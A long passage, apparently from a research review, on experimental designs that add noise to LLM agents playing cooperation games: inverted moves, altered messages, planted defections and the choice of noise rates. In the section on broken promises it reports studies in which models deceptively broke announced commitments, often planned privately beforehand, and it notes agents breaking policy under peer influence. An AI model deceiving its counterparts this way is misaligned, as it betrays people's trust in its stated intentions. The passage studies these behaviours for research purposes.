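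The prompt did not disclose the inversions, but it asked agents to consider whether they trusted the others' reports. It also told them to help the group reach the best outcome, which probably encouraged them to keep choosing stag.

In groups of five that needed three stags, the results depended heavily on which actions counted:

| Measure | One agent inverted (20%) | Four agents inverted (80%) |
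|---|---|---|
| Success if every agent chose stag (calculated) | 100% | 0% |
| Success by intended actions | 97.2% | 77.8% |
| Success by realised actions | 97.2% | 12.3% |

The calculated row changes abruptly at 40%. If all N agents choose stag and the program inverts F of those choices, N − F stags remain. The group needs M stags to succeed, so F/N can be at most 1 − M/N. With five agents and a threshold of three, that limit is 40%, or two agents. Inverting a third agent's choice makes the group fail even though every agent cooperated.

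Beyond the boundary, realised success becomes a sign that cooperation has weakened. With four agents inverted, the group can reach three stags only if at least two of those four chose hare, so the 12.3% came entirely from rounds in which some agents had not tried to cooperate.

As the number of inverted agents rose from one to four, realised success fell by 84.9 percentage points. Agents' choices can explain only the 19.4-point fall in success by intended actions. The other 65.5 points are the mechanical effect of the final inversion. This split probably understates how much individual agents changed, because a group still succeeds by intended actions when two of its five members choose hare.

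The points show a similar gap. With four agents inverted, each remaining agent averaged 1.44 points per round, compared with 3.03 if the intended actions had counted. These agents would have earned more by always choosing hare, which pays 2 points per round, so a high rate of intended cooperation is not necessarily evidence that they handled the errors well.

The agents seem to have responded to the altered transcript. They were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the reported choices were stag than when none were. When the program inverted the reported choices of three or four of the five agents, the visible history predicted the other agents' choices better than the hidden log did. When it inverted one or two, the hidden log was the better predictor. These are correlations, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that they show what caused the choices.

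In a smaller comparison with three models, the program replaced the picked agents' moves with random ones instead of inverting them. Realised success in the first round was 82% with random moves and 61% with inverted ones, but the two methods did not differ by the third round. The replacement method alone could explain the early gap if most agents chose stag, since random replacement leaves about half of those choices unchanged.

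The design cannot isolate the effect of false reports, because realised moves, reports and justifications all change together. Groups of five played no games without inversions, so the 19.4-point fall is measured from games with one inverted agent, which may already have affected play. Games lasted at most four rounds and the inversions never stopped, so agents had no chance to return to normal play after an isolated error.

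Liu and colleagues leave to future work a version that misreports moves without altering them. A stag hunt suits that design because an agent can learn from its own points only whether the group succeeded. If all five agents choose stag, the program can report two of them as hare without contradicting the 4 points that each agent receives, provided that agents see only their own scores. A third false report would expose the misreporting, because the transcript would show only two stags, too few for the group to succeed. Each agent that really chooses hare reduces the number of stags the program can safely misreport by one.

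## Altered messages between agents

Experimenters can alter the promises, warnings and explanations that agents send each other to test how much a pair relies on talking. In the pure design, the program changes only the text the receiver reads. The inverted stag hunt of Liu and colleagues is not a pure design, because every rewritten justification came with an inverted move.

### Ways to alter a message

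| Operation | What the receiver gets | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | No message | How much the pair relies on messages |
| Delay | The message, but after choosing a move | Whether a message has to come before the move |
| Swap | A message from another game | Whether a message has to fit this partner and this history |
| Reverse | The opposite stated intention | Whether the receiver acts on stated intentions |
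| Paraphrase | The same meaning in other words | Whether wording alone changes play |
| Generic text | Irrelevant sentences | Whether any text has an effect, whatever its content |

Dropped messages probably do most harm when players need to coordinate. In a stag hunt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, groups of four different models never cooperated without messages, but cooperated 96.7% of the time when each could send one word. Losing messages can also raise payoffs while reducing cooperation, so a broken channel can look like an improvement if only payoffs are measured. In the same study's public goods game, players contributed to a shared pool and could pay to punish one another. When the pool was multiplied by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens, because agents that signalled cooperation became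 targets.

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had two agents play a continuous prisoner's dilemma in which each change of move took up to 20 seconds to take effect. Mutual cooperation fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 and 20. The researchers attribute the fall to slower retaliation, which made defection more tempting. Delaying only the agents' messages would not slow retaliation, so it may not have the same effect.

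Swaps need a restriction, because most messages between cooperating agents promise cooperation, so a random swap would often replace one promise with another. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids a similar problem in a question-answering test by requiring each replacement message to come from a question with a different answer.

A design that reverses messages must specify how much of each message to reverse. If the program turns "I will cooperate, because we both earn more that way" into a threat to defect but leaves the reason unchanged, the message makes no sense. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) has separate conditions for a message's facts and reasoning and for its suggested answer. Using the same split in a game would show whether agents respond to a promise or to the argument for it.

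The experimenter should also confirm that each alteration reached the receiver. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Messages Go Wrong* by comparing the original message with the delivered one, and excluded faults that never arrived. Their agents worked together on tasks instead of playing games. About 21% of the failures gave no immediate sign of a problem, and this rose to 76% when part of a message was missing. Missing text can be just as hard to notice in a game, since "I will cooperate if you do" is still a normal sentence when cut to "I will cooperate".

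### AutoInject and the problem of edit rates

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoInject, an early method for adding errors to agents' messages at set rates, designed for cooperative tasks. One rate is the probability that a message from the faulty agent contains errors, and the other is the share of lines or sentences made wrong in that message. By default, AutoInject alters all of the faulty agent's messages and a fifth of the content in each, so a ten-sentence message gets two false sentences. A language model writes the errors.

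Huang and colleagues tested six multi-agent systems on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Each team had one faulty agent, and the other agents got no warning. AutoInject lowered average performance by about 12 points out of 100 with GPT-3.5 and 11 with GPT-4o, both now old models.

In three of the six systems, programming performance improved when the share of lines with errors in each message rose from 40% to 60%, because other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. In one case, an agent's request to fix an injected bug also led the team to fix one that was already there.

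Agents in a game have fewer ways to catch a false message than teammates working on a shared task. Teammates can check a line of code, but a player cannot check a promise before the partner moves, and the partner may have a reason to lie. Players still have the record of past moves as a second source of evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that teams with a second route for evidence to reach the final agent completed 53% of tasks despite faults, while the other two team structures completed about 3%.

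AutoInject's rates are also not comparable to the noise rate ε of an action flip. Every flip reverses a move, but editing a fifth of a message may change only the greeting, while adding the word "not" can reverse the message's meaning.

### Calibrating by changed readings

Measuring how often an edit changes a message's apparent meaning can make the rates more comparable. An independent reader, who may be a person or a different model, reads the original and edited versions in random order without knowing which is which. The reader labels the action the sender seems to intend in each version as cooperate, defect or unclear. The effective rate is the share of messages whose label differs between the two versions.

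The reader should see the same history as the receiver, since it can't interpret a message like "same as last time" without it. The reader must report which move the message announces, not predict which move the sender will make, because a reader who expects lies could predict the same move from a promise and a threat.

Suppose that the program edits 100 messages and the reader gives these answers:

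| Original reading | Edited: cooperate | Edited: defect | Edited: unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 69 | 6 | 5 | 80 |
| Defect | 2 | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| Unclear | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The program edited all 100 messages, but the reading changed for only 16, so the effective rate is 16%. Only eight of these changes were full reversals, equivalent to a corrupted report. Six other messages lost a clear meaning, and two gained one. To reach an effective rate of 5%, the program would have to edit about 31% of messages in the same way (0.05/0.16). To reverse 5% of announcements, it would have to edit about 63% (0.05/0.08).

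Readers sometimes give different answers to the same message, so the experimenter should also have them read some unedited messages twice. If 3% of those answers change, the edits account for only about 13 of the 16 percentage points. The sample of 100 is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for 16% is wide, from about 10% to 24%.

The calibration should use messages from the noisy games, because agents that notice misunderstandings may start to repeat their promises or state them more plainly. The same edits would then change the receiver's interpretation less often. Even at equal effective rates, an altered message may do less harm than a false report, because the receiver may not have believed the original claim.

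### Content, generic text and attribution

An altered message can affect play because of what it says, because it adds text to the prompt, or because it seems to come from the partner. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) separated these effects in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. Cheap talk is communication that doesn't directly change payoffs or commit players to any action. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other two-player games for ten rounds, with or without one-sentence messages before each move.

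The main measure was how often an agent changed its move from one round to the next. Messages reduced this from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. Much of the reduction came from Qwen and Granite, which changed their moves more than 90% of the time without messages. The measure treats constant defection and constant cooperation as equally stable, but cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also rose, from 59% to 82%.

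The researchers then replayed 38,400 decisions, keeping the history fixed and changing only the current message. If an agent chooses a given move with probability p in one round and p′ in the next, the expected rate of switching is

p(1 − p′) + (1 − p)p′

The table shows how many percentage points each version of the message lowered this rate by, compared with no message. Negative numbers mean more switching. The generic text listed plain facts, such as that the sky is blue.

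| Text shown before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, shown as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Agent's own message | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Generic text, labelled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Generic text, shown as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

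In all four models, replacing the partner's message with generic text that seemed to come from the partner caused more switching than deleting it, so replacement is not a neutral way to remove a message. Qwen's stability fell by 21.1 points when the message was replaced and by 12.9 when it was deleted. An experimenter who used only replacement would overestimate the effect of losing a message on Qwen by about eight points.

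Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, compared the same three options in simulated office tasks. Agents broke a policy in 21.4% of cases after reading a colleague's real recommendation, 5.0% after a neutral placebo and 1.0% with no message. The results again differed between the placebo and no message, so a message experiment needs both controls.

Qwen responded almost equally to its partner's message and to its own message relabelled as the partner's. Both players were copies of the same model and may have written similar messages, so swapping messages between such players could change very little. The calibration above would reveal this.

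The current message had almost no immediate effect on Granite, but messages reduced its switching by 73.5 points over whole games. Lorè and colleagues suggest that earlier messages or the accumulated interaction may explain the difference. Altering one message could therefore have no measurable effect on a model that depends heavily on a working message channel throughout the game.

### Broken promises without noise

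Models often break promises even without noise, so a false message does not prove that the channel altered it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games and found that the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. Eight of the models did so in 54% to 68% of scenarios, and Qwen3-30B in 29%. When a model could gain by breaking a promise at the group's expense, it did so 38.4% of the time. In most cases, the model's written reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise.

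The experimenters had assigned these announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make. The 56.6% is therefore limited evidence about honesty, but it is relevant to noise designs because a sender that sees the altered version of its own message may also fail to follow it. Keeping the original in the sender's history avoids this problem.

A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let models write their own announcements in groups of five over ten rounds. How often the models broke their announcements depended strongly on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma, where a group splits a restaurant bill equally and each member gains by ordering an expensive dish. In a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 broke none.

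Rates of broken announcements also changed during play. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma but only 6% in the second. A drop in trust after the first round could therefore have a cause other than the noise.

Suppose that a player reads a promise to cooperate and then sees its partner defect, in a game without action flips. Either the partner lied, or it honestly announced a defection and the program reversed the message. If defectors lie with probability l and noise reverses announcements at rate r, the probability that noise is to blame is

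r(1 − l) / [r(1 − l) + l(1 − r)]

With r at 5%, the chance that noise caused the false promise is 50% if defectors lie 5% of the time, 17% if they lie 20% of the time and 5% if they lie half the time. In the last two cases, a receiver that treats the false promise as deceit is usually right, even if it knows about the noise.

Noise can also lead an agent to actually break a promise. Suppose A and B each promise to cooperate, but the program reverses A's message. B reads that A will defect, so it defects to protect itself. A cooperates, scores 0 and sees that B has broken its promise. When A retaliates in the next round, it is responding to a real betrayal that the altered message caused.

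To separate deceit from noise, the experimenter needs control games with intact messages, which show how often each model breaks its promises in that game. It also helps to ask the models for a private plan before each message, as *When Agents Lie* did. Where models broke the most promises, over 90% of the breaches were already in the plan. However, the study cites evidence that private deliberation makes models more deceptive, so the control games should include the planning step too.

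Models also differ in how much they trust messages. In the diner's dilemma, Llama-4-Maverick tended to follow the others' announcements, while GPT-5.2 and Claude mostly did not. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round, compared with 2.62 for the Claude agents. Altered messages would probably affect Llama more, but a model that ignores messages is not necessarily better at recovering from errors. Instructions can also influence how much agents trust messages. In an earlier version of the cheap-talk study, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) told agents to interpret the other player's statements cautiously. Such an instruction has to be the same with and without noise.

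### Testing repair by talking

An experiment that alters only messages cannot test how agents respond to accidental moves, because the agents still choose every move. If two agents keep cooperating while the program garbles their messages, they may be very forgiving or may be ignoring the messages. If one agent defects after receiving a false threat, its partner is responding to a deliberate defection, not an accidental one.

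An experimenter can measure how much messages help agents repair cooperation by combining altered messages with action flips. The program flips one move to defection in half of the games, and it drops the messages that follow in half of the flipped games and half of the others. Suppose that three rounds after a flip, 80% of pairs with intact messages are cooperating again, but only 55% of pairs without messages, which have to recover through their moves alone. In games with no flip, the figures for the same round are 95% and 90%. Losing messages lowers cooperation by 25 percentage points after a flip and 5 points otherwise, so messages contribute about 20 points specifically to repair.

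The outcome measure has to be the agents' moves, not the tone of their messages, because *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) found that models' next moves often don't match their apologies.

In part of the cheap-talk study, Lorè and colleagues varied both the partner's last move and its current message, which stated either a mutually beneficial aim or a selfish one. The message's effect depended on the move. Averaged over the four games, the selfish message raised Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 points if the partner had last chosen the move that is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and lowered it by 24.3 points if the partner had chosen the other move. An experiment that altered messages only between cooperating partners would have missed the larger effect. But a switch can be toward or away from cooperation, and the histories were fixed, so these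 results do not show whether a cooperative message after a defection brings a pair back to cooperation.

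## Planted defections and supplied histories

Random flips occur at different points in different games, and some games contain none. An experimenter who wants to know how a model responds to a particular defection can schedule it in advance (a planted deviation). With a supplied history, the experimenter writes the earlier rounds and asks the model only for its next move. Both designs can create situations that a cooperative model would rarely reach by itself.

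### A planted betrayal in a market game

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) planted a betrayal in a Cournot game, which models a market where firms choose how much to produce. A firm that produces x units while its rival produces y earns x(15 − x − y). At equilibrium, both produce 5 units and each earns 25. If both cut production to 3.75, each earns 28.1, the highest equal profit possible. Two agents running on Gemini Pro started at 5 and reached 3.75 by round 5.

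In round 6 the program set one firm's output to 5.625, the most profitable output against a rival producing 3.75. The model running the other firm retaliated by raising its output to 5. In round 7 the program cut the first firm's output to 2.5, and the model returned to 3.75.

The model therefore forgave its rival, but the rival had done more than return to cooperation. The rival produced 2.5 units and earned 21.9, while the model produced 3.75 and earned 32.8, which compensated the model for the betrayal. Planting a return to 3.75 instead would show whether the model forgives without compensation. It is also unclear how far the model was punishing its rival, because 5 units is the equilibrium output.

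The paper's example prompt for another game tells the agent to match cooperative bids and punish exploitation. If the Cournot prompt did the same, the model may have been following instructions. Yao and colleagues present a single run as an illustration, so the test doesn't show how often Gemini would respond this way.

### Random and fixed opponents

An experimenter can also choose an opponent whose rule produces defections. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with 24 players, starting with two copies each of ten programmed strategies and two language models. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round. Over five phases, successful types gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. Selection tends to remove players that move at random, so in one tournament the program repeatedly reintroduced a random player.

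| Model | Cooperates after being exploited: standard tournament | With a permanent random player |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4% | 11.0% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that noise made both models more forgiving. But each prompt contained only the history of the current match, so a model could not apply what it had learned from the random player to other opponents. The standard tournament also had random players until its last phase. The published population counts imply that GPT-4o mini played 14 matches against random players in the standard tournament and 12 in the tournament with the permanent random player, so more matches against random players can't explain its higher rate of forgiveness.

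A change in the other opponents may explain the shift in GPT-4o mini's behavior that was attributed to noise. In a further tournament, mostly between language models, GPT-4o mini cooperated after 47.3% of the rounds in which its opponent had exploited it, a much larger shift. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance may also have contributed.

A random player is also a poor substitute for a cooperative partner that makes mistakes. It cooperates half the time whatever the model does, so always defecting against it earns 3 points per round on average, while always cooperating earns 1.5. A model that becomes more forgiving towards such a player is therefore making an error.

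Fixed opponents give the experimenter more control. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Nine of the most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against programmed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always defect, once per combination. The table shows how often some of the 25 models cooperated after each kind of opponent move, across ten games that test cooperation.

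| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Claude's 4.5% combines responses to first defections by usually cooperative opponents with responses to repeated defections by hostile ones, so the low figure does not by itself show a lack of leniency. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, always excuses a first defection, but in ten rounds against always defect it would cooperate after only one of the nine defections it could respond to, or 11%. Separate figures for the first defection after a run of cooperation would measure leniency better.

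Affonso suggests that rates of 4% to 9% prevent players from getting stuck in mutual defection. But at 4.5%, two copies of Claude would wait about 11 rounds on average before either tried to cooperate again, and most of the games were shorter than that.

### Asking for a move after every outcome

Pal and colleagues avoided mixing different situations by supplying the history. They described the standard prisoner's dilemma and the outcome of one previous round, then asked for a move. They asked each of five models 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes, and 50 times for the opening move. The answers give a complete memory-one strategy for each model, including responses to outcomes that never occurred when the models played one another in open-ended games.

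The Markov chain described earlier can use these strategies to predict how two copies of a model would fare under noise. The last column below gives these predictions for a very long game with 1% action flips.

| Model | Cooperates after CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Predicted cooperation with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | 87.3% |
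| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | 96.3% |

Without noise, all five would settle into full cooperation. GPT-4o's answers match the memory-one version of grim trigger. Once noise flips a cooperative move, both players defect until noise flips both defections in the same round. Their long-run cooperation rate is 1.5ε − ε², which approaches zero as errors become rarer.

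Claude's rule is to defect only after being exploited. Pal and colleagues call it Forgiver, the name of the strategy that did well in the turn-taking game described earlier. When both players move at once, two copies of the rule can't correct a flipped move, so they take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would. A second error ends this alternation by producing either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, after which both cooperate.

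Each round starts a feud with probability 2ε(1 − ε), or ends one already under way with the same probability. The pair therefore spends half its time feuding. One player cooperates in each round of a feud, so overall cooperation is close to ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. The exact rate is 0.75 − ε/2.

Gemini's answers are closest to win-stay lose-shift, but two copies of Gemini would cooperate less than two players using that strategy, because Gemini returns to cooperation after mutual defection only 42% of the time. The next table compares the three pure rules in games of different lengths, again with 1% noise.

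| Rule of both players | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 91% | 44% | 1.5% |
| Defect only after being exploited | 95% | 81% | 74.5% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Over ten rounds the rules differ by only six percentage points, because most games contain no flip. Tournaments without noise are no better at revealing the problem. Pal and colleagues calculated the results of 15 noise-free tournaments between strategies inferred in this way, and Claude's won 12. In the long run with noise, though, Claude's rule would cooperate with itself less than any other rule except GPT-4o's.

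Fifty answers also leave considerable uncertainty about rare responses. If a model cooperates in none of 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true cooperation rate reaches 7%. If GPT-4o cooperated 7% of the time after each of the three outcomes that include a defection, its predicted long-run cooperation would rise from 1.5% to 29%. The researchers set four of the five models to temperature 0, which makes answers nearly deterministic, so they may vary their moves more at the higher temperatures common in live play.

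### How the prompt changes the strategy

An inferred strategy describes how a model responds to a particular prompt. When Pal and colleagues added a sentence stating that the game would end with probability 0.01 after each round, Llama changed from a version of generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger. Its predicted cooperation under 1% noise fell from 96.3% to 1.5%. Claude always defected when instructed to maximise its own points.

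The amount of history matters too. Pal and colleagues repeated the questions with two previous rounds in the prompt. Llama cooperated in 13 of 50 trials when the prompt included only the round in which its partner had just exploited it. It cooperated in 3 when that round was described as the first of the game, and in 38 when a round of mutual cooperation came before it. The last case is the closest to an isolated error between cooperating partners, and results from the one-round prompt greatly underestimate Llama's leniency there.

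The two sets of answers predict different recovery times after the same error. Suppose two copies of a model are cooperating when noise flips one move, and no other errors occur. The table shows the calculated average number of rounds until both cooperate again.

| Model | Using answers with one round shown | Using answers with two rounds shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | Never |
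| GPT-4o | Never | Never |
| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 | 1.2 |

Even where Claude's entries are identical, the play they imply differs with the number of rounds shown. With one round shown, the players would take turns defecting, so each would cooperate half the time. With two, both would defect every second round and just one would defect in each round between, so each would cooperate a quarter of the time.

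A live model usually sees the full history, so its play may not match either set of answers. "Never" means only that none of the 50 answers would have broken the cycle. An experimenter can still use the predictions to decide what to look for after planting a real defection.

### Apologies after a set outcome

Ufeoshi and colleagues added communication to a supplied history. They told two copies of a model how the last round had ended, and each copy decided whether to apologise and wrote a message of up to 30 words. The copies then read each other's messages and chose their next moves. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also compensate its partner by taking on some of the partner's penalty points.

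The next table covers the 30 trials per model in which the prompt said that the first agent had defected while its partner cooperated. All four models apologised in every trial.

| Model | Offered compensation | Mutual cooperation after compensation | After an apology alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 | Only one case |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
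| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | No cases |

Compensation seems to help Gemini and hurt Claude, but the agents chose when to offer it, and whatever led an agent to offer it may also have influenced its next move. An experimenter could test the effect of compensation by assigning it at random. Gemini's results suggest this would be worthwhile, because in the 22 trials without compensation the apologising agent always cooperated, yet its partner still defected in 18.

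The researchers also report how often the exploited agent, whichever of the two it was, defected next. Mistral did so in 59 of 60 cases, Gemini in 39, Claude in 28 and GPT-5.5 in 2. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated after more than half of these defections, while Affonso recorded a rate of 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The change of version may not explain the difference, because the exploited agent in the apology experiment had usually just received an apology and did not face a long series of defections.

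Some failures to restore cooperation may have occurred because the models misunderstood the game. The moves had neutral names, and several messages from Claude and Mistral described mutual defection as cooperation. Claude apologised in 10 of the 30 trials that followed mutual cooperation, and both copies defected next in all 10. Asking the models which pair of moves gives the lowest total penalty would help distinguish such confusion from unwillingness to cooperate.

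The prompts said that the agent "chose" to defect, so every apology was for a deliberate act. To study recovery from errors, the experimenter could give half the agents a history in which noise changed their move, and tell their partners either the same thing or nothing. This would show whether models apologise differently for accidents, and whether their partners accept noise as the explanation.

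### Splitting one game into two branches

A planted deviation doesn't by itself show what would have happened without it. Two agents might have stopped cooperating anyway, for instance because the end of the game was near. A paired branch solves this problem by continuing the same game with and without the defection:

1. Two agents play normally until a chosen round, and the program saves both of their histories.
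2. In one branch, the round stands as played. In the other, the program changes one agent's cooperation to defection, along with the points and the reports.
3. The agents continue separately from each version, under the same settings.
4. The experimenter compares cooperation in the two branches, round by round.

The inferred strategies would produce different patterns in the altered branch. The table shows how many of the two players would cooperate in each round after the planted defection if no further errors occurred.

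| Continuation | 1 round later | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered branch | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude, from one-round answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude, from two-round answers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A few rounds are therefore enough to tell which prediction better fits Claude's behavior, whereas with random noise, an equally clear case might take many games to appear.

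A model may choose differently each time it answers the same prompt, so each branch needs several continuations. Comparing unaltered continuations with one another shows how much the game varies by chance. The experimenter should average the results for each saved history before comparing histories, because fifty continuations of one game give a better estimate for that game but can't replace fifty different games.

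If both agents continue to play freely, the branch tests whether the pair recovers. To test one agent's forgiveness, the experimenter can instead replace its partner with a program that defects until the agent retaliates and cooperates after that. The experimenter can also create branches from the same saved history with a false report or an altered message, so that each of the three types of noise occurs at the same point in the game.

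How a model responds to a planted defection may depend on when the defection occurs, because models form beliefs about their partners during the game. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in 30-round games against five fixed strategies, measuring after each sentence of reasoning which strategy the model thought it was facing. As mutual defections accumulated against tit-for-tat, the model increasingly mistook its opponent for one that always defects, and therefore kept defecting when cooperation would have been the better choice. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying tit-for-tat, it had considered the right answer earlier in its reasoning.

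Planting the defection at several points in the game would show whether an established record of cooperation protects against this mistake. The experimenter could also ask copies of the agents in both branches the same study's questions, so that answering does not influence the game.

### When a planted defection counts as an accident

If a prompt never mentions errors, an agent has little reason to think that a planted defection was an error. In the earlier Bayesian formula, the probability of an accident is zero when the noise rate is zero. Retaliation may then be a sensible response to what looks like a deliberate betrayal. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more forgiving once it knew that its partner could make mistakes.

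The experimenter can make a planted defection plausible as an accident by telling the agents about random flips and planting no more than such noise would normally produce. At a 5% noise rate, for example, two players would average one flip between them in a ten-round game. A more honest method is to generate real random flips and analyse only games in which the first flip occurs in the chosen round. This keeps the description of the noise true but discards many games.

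Supplied histories have a different weakness. They may show a model making moves it would never have chosen, and they lack the reasoning that would normally accompany those moves. This matters less for some questions about noise, because when noise flips a model's cooperation to defection and the program doesn't disclose it, the model also reads a history containing a defection it never chose. Pal and colleagues' question about what a model does after exploiting its partner therefore closely matches the model's situation after an undisclosed flip of its own move. It is a less reliable guide to what the model would do after deciding to exploit someone.

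## Choosing the noise rate and what agents are told

An experimenter can choose exactly when an error occurs by planting a defection, but with random noise they can set only how often errors occur on average. The rate has to be high enough to produce errors and low enough to give agents time to recover from one before the next. The experimenter also has to decide what to tell agents about the noise, since that affects whether retaliation is a sensible response.

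### How often to add errors

If two agents play ten rounds and noise flips each move with probability ε, the chance that none of the 20 moves flips is (1 − ε)²⁰, or 36% when ε is 5%. A game without a flip provides no evidence about recovery. After a flip, the chance that the next three rounds contain no further flip is (1 − ε)⁶. Three rounds are enough for two win-stay lose-shift players to recover from a flip or a false report.

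The last two columns of the table combine these requirements. They show how often a game's first error affects only one player and is followed by three clean rounds.

| Noise rate | No flip in ten rounds | Three clean rounds after a flip | Usable first error, 10 rounds | Usable first error, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 94% | 12% | 80% |
| 5% | 36% | 74% | 37% | 72% |
| 10% | 12% | 53% | 39% | 50% |
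| 12.5% | 7% | 45% | 35% | 42% |

The share of ten-round games with a usable first error peaks at about 40% near a noise rate of 8%, and hardly changes between 5% and 12.5%. Lower rates work better for longer games and for agents that recover slowly. If recovery takes ten rounds, the chance that no second flip interrupts it is 82% at 1% noise but only 36% at 5%.

The noise rate also changes the incentives. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated what players in their game would earn against a tit-for-tat partner when cooperating gives the partner 1.5 times what it costs the player. At a noise rate of 1/16, tit-for-tat would earn 5.87 units per game and always defecting would earn 4.27. At 1/8, tit-for-tat would earn 5.09 and always defecting would earn 5.23. If agents cooperate less at the higher rate in such a game, they may be responding correctly to the payoffs rather than failing to cope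 with errors. The effect of noise can also be abrupt. Cooperation by Mahadew and Shock's intention-reading agents collapsed between noise rates of 10% and 15%. Testing at least two rates guards against generalizing from one side of such a threshold.

Agents' own mistakes add to the injected noise. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a tit-for-tat player who misremembers its partner's last move with probability p plays like one with a perfect memory and a noise rate of

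ε + p − 2εp

The same formula gives the total rate when a model randomly departs from its own strategy. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* treats models' departures from the nearest textbook rule as an implied noise rate, which ranges from 7.3% for Grok 4.20 to 21.2% for GPT-5.4 Nano. If those departures were random, 5% injected noise would produce a total rate of 12% for Grok and 24% for GPT-5.4 Nano. Some of the departures are probably deliberate, so these totals are upper estimates. Even so, two models may face different amounts of noise at the same injected rate, so each needs control games without injected noise.

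### Which moves to flip

If the program draws each flip independently, the description given to agents is exactly true and they can't predict the next error, but some models will get more errors than others by chance. In 30 ten-round games at 5% noise, a model and its partner would have an average of 30 flips between them. The totals for two such batches would differ by eight or more about a third of the time.

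Reusing the random seed gives every model the same schedule of flips, which removes this difference. Affonso similarly used fixed opponents so that differences in opponents' behavior could not explain differences between models. Even with a shared schedule, the effect of a flip depends on the move the model chose, so the same flip can turn one model's cooperation into defection and another's defection into cooperation.

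Giving every model the same schedule also means that an unrepresentative schedule affects them all. This happened at Harvard, where most sessions used the same sequence of game lengths. About 41% of games should have ended within four rounds, but none of the first nine paid games in that sequence did. Using many schedules, and running every model on each one, reduces this risk.

With one-sided noise, the program flips cooperation to defection but never the reverse. Every flip is an error that the pair has to recover from, and noise cannot raise the score of two players who always defect. One-sided noise also makes cooperation a clearer signal of intent. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that its partner intends to defect, but sees it cooperate. If noise flips moves in both directions 5% of the time, there is a 50% chance that the cooperation was an accident, whereas with one-sided noise it must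 have been deliberate.

The disadvantage of one-sided noise, as with recording unreadable answers as defections, is that accidents can no longer end a cycle of retaliation. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players average 1 point per round, compared with 2.25 under ordinary noise. Results from the two kinds of noise therefore should not be put on the same scale.

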